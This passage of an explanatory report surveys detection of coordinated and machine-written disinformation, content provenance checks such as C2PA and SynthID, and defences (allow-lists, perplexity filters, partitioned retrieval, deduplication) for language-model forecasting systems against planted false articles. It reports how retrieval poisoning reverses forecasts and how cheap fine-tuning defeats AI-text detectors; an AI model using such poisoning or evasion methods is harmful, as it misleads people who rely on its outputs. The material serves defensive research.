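Iannucci and colleagues' best result was a median F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same messages. The best of 20 methods tested earlier in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) scored 0.39 on the same operations. However, Iannucci's team gave their program the number of labelled accounts in each network, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

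The platforms' lists may also make detection look easier than it is. Iannucci and colleagues got their best results from models of chance that ignored people's daily habits, which suggests that the labelled accounts made little effort to imitate normal timing. Accounts that hide better may be missing from the lists. The researchers who compiled the data also sampled the ordinary accounts in a way that could have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

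### Campaigns written by language models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided the problem of incomplete lists by creating their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added invented channels to their copy of the data, usually ten at a time, without posting anything on Telegram itself. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover, plus either one or four posts promoting a fictional story.

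The table gives the AUC of each detector when the campaign left the trace it looks for and when it did not.

| Detector | Trace present | Trace absent or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same moments | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

A fifth detector, which looked for shared links, worked perfectly, but only when the posts contained one. The detector that looked for similar meaning did best because it converts each post, in English or Russian, into numbers that represent its content. It found every campaign that published four posts a day per channel, even when half the channels wrote in another language. The lower figures in its row are for vaguer stories that each channel promoted only once a day.

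Even with an AUC of 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, only one from the campaign. At that AUC, about 12 of the 195 real channels rank above a typical campaign channel. At 0.87, about 25 do.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the campaign but flags many real channels. When the detector found 80% of the hardest campaign, in which each channel restated the story in its own style, it also flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32 real channels for eight false ones. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same news agencies look alike, and an event detector may depend on such channels for early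 reports.

Detection could get worse if more people write with language models. In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones run by a language model. The typical similarity score of the innocent channels was about 40 times higher than in the real data, and the AUC fell to about 0.6 for a campaign that the detector had previously found perfectly. This is an extreme case, because real Telegram users will not all write with the same model.

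The detector also flagged several of the simulated channels that began to repeat the campaign's story after seeing it, so similar content alone is not enough to distinguish a campaign's accounts from those of people it has persuaded.

### Judging the text itself

Software can also look for signs of machine writing in a single post. Some methods, including DetectGPT (2023), use the probabilities a language model assigns to the words. These methods work best with access to the model that wrote the text. Others train a classifier on labelled human and machine writing.

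Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested both on short posts. They took 11,000 tweets written before March 2022 on subjects such as Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had language models write posts on the same subjects. They also fine-tuned (further trained) some models on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets, which made those models' posts more like human ones in length and in use of emojis and links.

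The table shows how often detection software and people correctly classified posts when the machine-written ones came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the posts in the software tests were written by people, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 94.5% | 49.4% |
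| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The 71.6% is optimistic, because a defender would rarely have posts known to come from the attacker's private model. Training the classifier on posts from a closely related model was less effective. For one small open model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training posts came from a version fine-tuned on more tweets. The generators Dawkins and colleagues tested all date from 2024.

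A careless operator may still be easy to spot. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, the model was given examples of each channel's posts but no extra training on them. A simple classifier distinguished its posts from the channels' real posts with an AUC of 0.96.

Even correctly identifying a post as machine-written reveals little about whether it is true. Someone escaping a fire might use a language model to translate a warning, and a paid operator can write a false one by hand. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text detection with evidence about the account and its connections.

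### Why real emergencies look like coordination

An emergency produces many of the patterns that detectors of coordinated accounts look for. People post about the same place at the same time, use the same few words and repeat the same official warning. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) identifies share buttons on news websites as a simple source of error, because they suggest a ready-made text and strangers who press them can publish identical posts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds that shared emotions and viral trends can align people's posts without a deliberate plan.

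Some real coordination is also useful. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) treats authenticity and harm as separate questions, since genuine people can coordinate and fake accounts can be harmless. Software is much better at finding coordination than at telling whether it is authentic or harmful, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025).

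Genuine activity can rise sharply. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels published 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, about ten times the usual daily number. That summer, a tenth of forwards came within about two minutes of the original post, so a rule that treated such speed as suspicious would have flagged many ordinary channels. At the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign, the detector that looks for similar words wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 56% of the channels that collect open-source reports during the first two weeks of the war.

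Scheduled events can cause the same confusion. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* trained a classifier on patterns of shared activity and tested it on Twitter communities. When members of the US Congress posted about the State of the Union address in February 2019, the classifier wrongly labeled their activity a campaign. Its precision was 98.5% on campaigns and communities in its training data. On new ones, precision fell to 60% when campaigns made up about a third of the cases, and to 28% when they made up about a ninth.

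Changing the time limit changes which errors occur. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 known operations. Short windows found tightly synchronised accounts but missed slower ones. Long windows found more of the slow activity but also connected people who had independently reposted something popular. Overlapping the windows made little difference. The researchers consider spreading emergency information a legitimate use of coordination.

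A detector that must act within minutes has little time to resolve this. In the earlier example of a burst alarm, a real explosion produced 44 posts against a threshold of 14. If a filter discarded three-quarters of those posts as suspicious copies, the remaining 11 would not trigger the alarm. Without the filter, a burst of false posts would trigger it too.

Waiting for more evidence would help detection, but it would lose the speed that is social media's main advantage. Toretter usually sent its earthquake emails within a minute, whereas Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detectors analysed two weeks of posts. An account created for a single event might never reach the ten posts and ten shared items that Silva and colleagues require.

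### Access to platform data

Outside researchers now have less data for improving these methods. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce report on the problem. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The loss of access has affected studies such as that of Dawkins and colleagues, who used tweets that other academics had collected before X began charging.

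Researchers can also get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to share data with eligible researchers. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* describes two forms of access. One covers public information such as posts, likes and shares. The other covers internal records, including which content individual users saw, and requires a regulator's approval. But the platforms supply the data themselves, so researchers need other sources to check it. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk that described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

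Platforms can also publish more about each account. In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where it believes an account is based. The label can expose a supposed eyewitness who is posting from another continent. It can also mislead, because a virtual private network makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and people in countries with censorship have good reasons to use one. It also doesn't show who is paying the account's owner.

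### Whether detection still raises an attacker's costs

The argument that detection still works rests mainly on persistent campaigns. In the real Telegram data, the detector that compares posts by meaning found every campaign that published four posts a day per channel, even when a language model had reworded or translated the posts. It struggled only with campaigns that had cut their output by three-quarters. An operator who loses a network must also replace it, and accounts with a believable history take months to build.

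Rewording a post now costs almost nothing. Dawkins and colleagues paid between 3 cents and $26 to fine-tune each of their models, which was enough to reduce a commercial detector's accuracy to chance. Defenders have lost data and still test their methods mostly on operations that platforms caught. None of these studies measured what real attackers spend, so the effect on their costs is an inference.

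Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different attacks. A campaign that tries to shift opinion over several weeks leaves a long record, and detection can force it to become smaller or slower. An attacker who wants to trigger one false alert needs only a few minutes. Ten accounts posting once each could supply the ten extra posts that set off the burst alarm described earlier, and the detector for posts with similar meanings might not identify them until long after the alert had gone out.

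## What provenance checks can and cannot prove

A detector that needs days of posts is too slow to stop a false alert that takes ten minutes to create. Checking a file's provenance, the record of its origin and edits, is faster because software can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second. A successful check shows who signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since, but an analyst still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

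### How a content credential works

A content credential is a signed record of origin and edits that travels with a file. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA describes a process that, for a photograph, works roughly like this:

1. **Hash.** The camera runs the image data through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same one.
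2. **Record.** The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, such as when and where it took it, and adds the hash.
3. **Signature.** The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored inside the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one.
4. **Edits.** If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record with the crop and the new hash, and signs it with its own key.
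5. **Check.** The reader's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and examines the certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the key belongs to a particular company or product. The software also needs to have the issuer on its list of trusted ones.

If a forger changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in its signed provenance record, and changing the hash to match invalidates the signature. The forger could replace the record with one signed with another key, but a careful reader would see a different signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials* therefore bases trust decisions on the signer's identity.

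The history can have gaps. A program that doesn't support the standard may crop a picture without recording the change, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop. If someone combines several pictures, the record usually leaves out the pixels of the originals, so the reader has to rely on the editing program's statement that it checked the originals' credentials.

### From the satellite to the user

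A satellite image usually passes through more organisations than a news photograph does. *SITH*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), describes a typical chain of dozens of organisations with uneven security that exchange files over open networks. ESA supports a project to sign satellite data at every step, but existing checks cover only parts of that chain.

The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple announced in September 2026, has a camera sensor that signs its own pixels, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). A satellite sensor could in principle do the same, but there appear to be no public reports of a commercial imaging satellite that does.

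*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) reports that the main credential the international committee for space data standards recommends for authentication is the X.509 certificate, which websites also use. A ground station can use it to check who sent data over the radio link. The recommendation does not show how many operators follow it, and the certificate does not protect data after it reaches the ground.

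Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, has a public traceability service. Under ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service ICD* (2024), an organisation can register a signed trace when it creates, copies or deletes an image file, or declares it obsolete. The trace contains the file's name and hash and can list the files used to make the image. Users can therefore follow an image's processing from raw data (level 0) through calibrated data (level 1) to a finished product (level 2). If they discover a calibration error at level 1, they can also find the affected level 2 images.

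Anyone can check a file without creating an account. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's *trace-cli*, a free program, recalculates the hash and checks the signature on the trace. A match shows that the user has the same file the producer registered. ESA also lets producers register hashes for separate parts of an image, so a user who has downloaded only the infrared band may be able to check it.

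Capella Space, a commercial operator of radar satellites, sends hashes of the image and its metadata with each order. The company's *Digital signature digest file* explains how customers compare them but, despite its title, doesn't describe a public-key signature. The comparison would reveal a change to the image alone, but someone who replaced both the image and the list of hashes would go undetected.

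| Stage | Check | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | No public example found for commercial satellites | |
| Radio link | X.509 certificate (recommended) | The data came from the expected sender |
| Processing | Signed Copernicus trace | The file is the one the producer registered |
| Delivery | Capella's list of hashes | The file matches the list that came with it |
| Social media | A screenshot or converted copy matches none of these | |

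The last row matters most for false images of war damage. A genuine Copernicus image that someone exported as a JPEG and posted would fail the hash check, just as a fake would. An event-detection system can therefore use the traces if it downloads images directly from Copernicus, but not if it collects pictures from X.

The project to cover the whole chain was still at an early stage in March 2025. ESA listed it as a demonstration, and its developers had worked out requirements from users' needs and set up their software environment. Guardtime, a company that sells hash-based integrity records, claims that a long-term archive of space data uses its product.

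Signed files would be especially useful when a supplier closes its archive, as Planet Labs did for the Middle East during the Iran war. If a newspaper published a signed original, readers could check it without access to Planet's archive.

### What SynthID can show

A watermark is a hidden mark that a generator puts in its output so that software can recognise it later. Because the mark is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot that discards a content credential, which is stored in an attached record.

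A simplified watermark shows how this works. The generator and the detector share a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel. The generator makes the +1 pixels one unit brighter and the −1 pixels one unit darker, on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pattern and takes the average. A marked picture gives about 1 and an unmarked one about 0, with a typical error of:

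σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the brightness values and N is the number of pixels. If σ is 50 and the picture has a million pixels, the typical error is 0.05, so an unmarked picture would practically never reach 1 by chance. In a 100-by-100-pixel crop, the error rises to 0.5, and about 2% of unmarked pictures would reach 1. SynthID, Google's watermark, uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also depends on a faint signal spread across the picture.

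During the Iran war, Summers ran Google's detection tool on a supposed photograph of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, lying under rubble, and it found the watermark. Iranian state media had already reported that air strikes had killed Khamenei in his office. The result was strong evidence that Google's AI had made the picture, but no evidence that Khamenei was still alive.

The same tool's result for the Tehran Times picture did not show which part AI had generated. Real strikes had damaged the base in the picture, so a program that treated the watermark as proof that no attack had happened would have been wrong.

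A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because many generators do not add SynthID and later editing can destroy the mark. Nobody knows the real mix of generators, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst checks 100 fake and 100 genuine pictures, and 40 of the fakes came from generators that add the mark. If the tool finds the mark in 80% of those 40, it will flag 32 fakes and miss 68. Even if it wrongly flags none of the genuine pictures, 68 of the 168 pictures with negative results, or about 40%, are fake.

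Google defended its short-lived image generator in Google Earth by saying that anyone unsure about a picture could ask its Gemini app to check for the watermark. Korda wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that researchers had quickly disproved this.

Positive results may also become harder to interpret. MacRumors reported that Apple plans to include SynthID in most edited images starting later in 2026, depending on the edit. A genuine photograph that someone had only retouched could then test positive, and analysts would need to know which kind of edit had added the mark.

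In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. They also cite research in which people removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Their preferred defence combines a signed record with a watermark that contains an identification number. If a platform strips the record, software can use the number to find a stored copy. Microsoft helped found C2PA and so has an interest in the standard, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues still expect advanced adversaries such as states to defeat every method they examined.

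Fingerprints are hashes designed to stay the same after small changes to a picture. Young and colleagues consider them less suitable for public checks. Different pictures can have matching fingerprints, so a person should review each match.

### False scenes with valid signatures

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since a particular key signed it. The picture can still mislead. For example, a camera would correctly sign a photograph of an inflatable tank.

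Photographing a screen can also give a fake the signature of a genuine camera. In 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer, got a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture of a screenshot. He relied on a flaw in that camera, but a camera without the flaw could also sign a picture of a screen, because it records whatever is in front of the lens. The signature would correctly identify the camera and the time even though the reader would be misled about the scene.

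Signatures do not stop a trusted insider from falsifying data. If the Institute for the Study of War had signed its maps automatically, the unauthorised edit of November 2025 would probably have received a valid signature. The same applies to a supplier that alters its own product, as Yandex seems to have done with the fake forest near Kronstadt. A signature would at least have recorded who was responsible and, if the supplier kept each signed version, when the change appeared.

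### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon began offering signed photographs on the Z6III with an update on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). It confirmed a fault eight days later and suspended the service. Horshack then got his camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

Suspending the service did not stop cameras that already had certificates from signing more pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). In September Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers' pictures also lost their proof of origin.

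Revoking a certificate helps only if the reader's software checks for revocation, and the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fake failed it. Many months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that Adobe's tool still rated the signature as valid. Another tool rated it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, which could be consistent with Nikon's notice, because the notice described the revocation as still to come.

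Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is optional for privacy reasons. With the method C2PA allows, software queries an online service about one certificate at a time, which could reveal what a reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer that software download a list of all revoked certificates, so that it doesn't reveal which certificate it is checking, but the standard forbids this.

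Their other findings also matter for event detection, which depends on time and place:

- **Time.** They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning.
- **Place.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS position in a part of the file that the signature did not cover. They changed the position, and a tool displayed the false one.
- **Expiry.** An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

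A program that trusted these fields could date an old explosion to today, or place a real one in the wrong city, while the signature still appeared valid. It could also reject genuine evidence because a certificate had expired.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider the cryptography underlying C2PA sound and attribute its problems to the way the standard uses it. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Google and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues are more optimistic, but they also want cameras to keep keys in secure hardware and checking tools to update their trusted lists after incidents. They note that the January version lets certificates reflect how secure a device is, so software could give less weight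 to images from poorly protected cameras.

### When honest processing changes the pixels

Apple's system shows why signing at the sensor isn't enough. Software has to turn the sensor's raw measurements into a normal photograph by filling in the colours, correcting for the lens, adjusting the brightness and compressing the result. Each step changes the data, so the finished picture no longer matches the sensor's signature.

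Apple's solution is to process photos on its own servers. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes the method in detail. The phone uploads the signed raw image, and a protected cloud service checks the signatures, develops the picture in a documented way and signs the finished JPEG. The reader then trusts Apple's service instead of the software on the phone.

The drawback is that the service needs access to the raw picture. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the system and ran two approved programs on 27 photographs. Both passed the same security checks and returned identical JPEGs, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per picture, enough to reconstruct almost perfectly the small version it had processed (64 by 64 pixels). Approving a program and checking its output therefore cannot rule out that it secretly keeps data, which could matter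 to someone photographing soldiers or police. The experiment does not show that Apple keeps anything.

Satellite images need even more processing, since suppliers also fit them to a map and may correct for the atmosphere. The Copernicus traces track this processing by linking each new file to the one before it, but they don't repeat the calculations, so a user still has to trust that the organisation at each step did what it recorded.

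### Verified accounts and web addresses

Text has less protection than images. According to Young and colleagues, signed records work only for text in certain formats, such as Office documents and PDFs. Text watermarks are unreliable in short passages, and paraphrasing can remove them. A system that reads news or posts therefore usually has to judge an item by the website or account that published it.

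A website's security certificate shows that the reader has reached the owner of that web address. This can expose a copy of CNN's site at another address, although the impostor can get a valid certificate for that address. The certificate does not show that an article is true. Reuters itself published the false tariff headline on 7 April 2025, so a check of the address would have passed.

An account check has the same limit, and it also cannot rule out that someone else is using the account. In 2013, hackers used the real Associated Press account to post a false tweet about explosions at the White House. Verification badges show even less. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, warns that a blue check mark on X does not prove that an account is legitimate or that its information is accurate. Hammer Capital, the small account with the earliest known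 post of the tariff headline, had a paid check mark.

Confirming the publisher still helps against impostors. For example, it would have exposed the account that used MizarVision's name. But the check helps only if the forecasting system uses the result, and Lu and Zhang found that changing the publisher's name on a false article made almost no difference to the forecast.

### Adoption and marking laws

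Adoption is growing, but no reliable figure appears to exist for the share of images that carry a credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes credentials, had over 6,000 members in August 2026, according to Adobe Research, which helps lead it. Cameras that support C2PA include Google's Pixel 10, Leica's M11-P and Canon's EOS R1. Apple's separate system works only with the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models, users have to turn it on, and capture was not available in the EU or China at launch. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that marking duties would start in August 2026 in both the EU and California. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. California requires a hidden mark, the option of a visible one and a public detection tool. From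 January 2027 California will also require large platforms to detect and keep certain provenance data, and from January 2028 new cameras sold there must offer to record it. These dates may have changed, since California was still amending its law when Young and colleagues wrote and either law could have been amended later.

### What requiring credentials would cost

A missing credential currently reveals little, because users can delete it before posting and platforms can remove it when they process an upload. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter deletion, a platform would have to treat every file without a credential as suspicious. That would require credentials on genuine material as well as AI output.

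A missing credential is stronger evidence that an image is fake when more genuine images have credentials. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 images are fake and that no fake has a valid credential. If 2% of the genuine images have credentials, 982 images have none, and about 10% of those are fake, almost the same share as among all 1,000. If 90% of the genuine images have credentials, only 190 images have none, and 100 of them, or 53%, are fake. Rejecting all 190 would remove every fake but also 90 genuine images. Many of those would probably come from people with older phones, small newsrooms without technical staff, and witnesses who removed the credential to hide their identity or location.

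People already reject genuine evidence from witnesses. After the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, the country's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that this forced the victims to prove that their deaths and grief were real. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online for his family. Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. A provenance credential could have helped in both cases, but requiring one would have supported the accusers.

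C2PA replies that credentials are voluntary and that it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people place less trust in anything without a credential. It publishes the standard royalty-free so that small organisations can use it, and the core standard doesn't require a creator's name. Its explainer gives the example of a witness who films police violence and sends the signed video to a human rights organisation, which removes the details that identify the witness and signs the edited version. This protects the witness if they have a suitable device and know an organisation that others trust.

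The reply is a reasonable description of the standard, but C2PA does not control how others use it. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. Young and colleagues recognise the danger and call for research into how to display results without discrediting genuine material that has no record. An event-detection system could avoid most of the harm by treating a valid credential as evidence about a file's origin and a missing one as almost no evidence. As adoption rises, however, a missing credential will become a better sign of a fake, and operators will have a stronger reason to filter out witnesses whose files lack one.

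## Designing systems that tolerate false inputs

Rejecting every file without a credential helps keep out forgeries, but it also excludes files from honest witnesses. Most defences involve a similar trade-off at some stage of processing. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models that search for text, groups defences by whether they act during the search, during ranking, during answer writing or after an error is discovered. A fair test measures how much of an attack each defence stops and how much it changes the output when there is no attack.

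### Approved publishers and predictable text

The simplest defence is an allow-list, which admits only approved publishers. Lu and Zhang limited their standard forecaster to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in its archive, out of about 10,600. When the attack used five false articles per question from obscure websites, this cut the reversal rate from 74% to 14%, about the noise floor. The Brier score without an attack hardly changed (0.250 before, 0.248 after).

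The allow-list failed when the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, because the forecaster checked only a label stored with each article. The reversal rate rose to 77%. A system that recorded the web address it fetched each page from, or accepted only signed feeds, would be harder to fool, but it would still accept a false story that an approved outlet carried. Zhang and Stadie note that search indexes include paid press-release services, which an allow-list would admit. The false announcement about Walmart and Litecoin went out through such a service.

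An allow-list may also do more harm than the Brier score shows. This one excluded four in five publishers, and if one of them was a local website that was first to report a real event, losing it would barely change a score averaged over 500 questions.

Another defence uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of an article the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

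perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the text's perplexity would be 8. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. In Lu and Zhang's test, the median perplexity was 2.9 for false articles and 8.9 for genuine ones. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles removed all the false ones, or 92% of them when a different model was used to calculate perplexity.

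This protection disappeared when the false articles were less predictable. Their median perplexity rose to 5.8, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest reversed 67% of opposing forecasts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried the opposite rule, flagging text with unusually high perplexity on the assumption that planted text reads badly. On one of their three datasets, it missed every planted passage. Filtering out text at both extremes would discard more genuine news and still let through false articles with perplexity in between.

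### Asking a model to remove false passages

Zhang and Stadie tested a filter that used the content of passages. After the search, the forecasting model read each of the five passages separately, along with the date, and classified it as fabricated or not. The system discarded the flagged passages and forecast from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages were left, so the model had only the question.

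The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the rate at which forecasts reversed when the model had not read the article. But the model cannot check recent events, so the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers added as a control.

On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions (up, down or too small to act on). Rerunning the unprotected system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about nine percentage points. The filter also left fewer forecasts large enough to act on. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been that large stayed so and kept the same direction. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but it was close to chance even without the filter.

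The filter was much weaker against genuine articles in which one fact had been changed. It removed 35% of them, and the reversal rate was 32% with or without it. These altered articles were less persuasive than wholly invented ones, so the filter still reduced an attacker's best reversal rate from 74% to 32%.

### Why a median resists one false article

Partitioned retrieval limits how many forecasts each false article can reach, without trying to recognise which articles are false. The idea comes from Xiang, Wu and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). Their system puts passages into separate groups, produces an answer from each group and combines the answers. For some questions, they could prove a minimum answer quality even against an attacker who knew the defence, as long as the number of malicious passages stayed below a limit.

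Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts and made one forecast from each part alone. Their system reported the median, which for eight numbers is the average of the fourth and fifth in order. Suppose that the forecasts would be 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 without a false article, and that the article raises any forecast it affects to 0.95. The table shows the case in which the article affects the lowest forecasts first.

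| Forecasts changed to 0.95 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The median barely moves until half of the forecasts have changed, and then it jumps. The mean drifts upwards from the start.

In the experiment, partitioning cut the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, because the researchers gave the article to all eight forecasts in the unprotected system but to only one in the partitioned system. When the systems ran their own searches, on a different set of questions, the rate fell from 22% to 14%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

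Partitioning changed 21% of decisions on days without an attack, while simply re-running the eight-forecast system changed 9%. It also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. A true report that only one outlet carries reaches few of the forecasts, just as a false one does.

Lu and Zhang made one forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and took the median. Without an attack, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their forecaster had tended to raise its probabilities as it read more articles. When they used the median, one false article reversed 18% of forecasts, near the noise floor, but five reversed 52%, because five of the roughly seven forecasts then came from false articles and the attacker controlled the median.

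Newer methods of combining answers may have the same limit. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes one whose default test includes one false text among the eight retrieved (20%, rounded down). Good results in that test would be weak evidence that the method can withstand an attacker who supplies most of the texts.

### How many parts the copies reach

An attacker can reach more parts by publishing more copies. If m articles fall at random into eight parts, each part has a chance of (7/8)^m of receiving none. The average number of parts with at least one is therefore:

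8 × (1 − (7/8)^m)

This gives an average of 1 part containing a copy for one article, 3.3 for four and 7.1 for sixteen. Four articles land in four different parts 41% of the time, and four affected parts are enough to move the median in the example above. With sixteen articles, almost every part has a copy, so the median no longer protects the forecast if each search finds the copy in its part.

The searches do not find every copy. When there was only one copy, the search of the part containing it found it 72% of the time. At that rate, the formula becomes 8 × (1 − (1 − 0.72/8)^m), which predicts that 2.5 forecasts will read a copy when there are four copies and 6.2 when there are sixteen. The measured figures were lower, at 2.4 and 5.4, probably because a story that ranks poorly in one part often ranks poorly in the others.

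Zhang and Stadie also combined partitioning with the passage filter, so that each of the eight forecasts discarded suspicious passages from its own part. Four differently written versions of an invented story had raised the reversal rate from 15% to 38% under partitioning alone. Adding the filter lowered the rate to 11%, about the same as the 9% in a plain re-run. The next table shows the results for copies of a genuine article with one fact changed.

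| Altered copies | Parts containing a copy (formula) | Forecasts that found one | Forecasts with one left after filtering | Reversal, partitioning alone | Reversal, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 25.9% | 17.9% |

Sixteen copies beat the combination under the researchers' preset rule, which required a rise of at least ten points over the result for four copies. On average, only 3.1 of the eight forecasts for each question still had a copy after filtering, but for 38% of the questions a majority did, which could be enough to move the median. The evidence is thin because the test used only 42 questions and the 18% reversal rate was not clearly different from the 9% in a plain re-run. The attack did clearly change more decisions, 17% compared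 with 9%.

The combination has larger drawbacks on ordinary days. It changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run, and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 calls to a language model, whereas the simplest forecaster needs one.

Partitioning also requires control of the index, the searchable collection of articles, and nobody has that control over the open web. A firm with its own collection of news, as Bridgewater has, could partition that collection but not whatever its agents found elsewhere. Systems that search only the web can use only the other defence, the filter.

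### Counting origins instead of articles

An attacker would gain less from copying a false report if the system counted all the copies as one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this on language models that decide which claims from the news to accept. Phi4 accepted 21% of lies about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such a note so strictly that it also rejected true claims.

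Metales and colleagues therefore removed the copies from the model's input. Their software linked a report to an earlier one if their wording overlapped heavily, or if fewer than 40% of the later report's names, figures and quotations were new. The table shows the share of claims that phi4 accepted when the researchers inserted them into real news articles.

| Claim | All reports shown | One report per group of copies |
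|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% |
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% |
| False, reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
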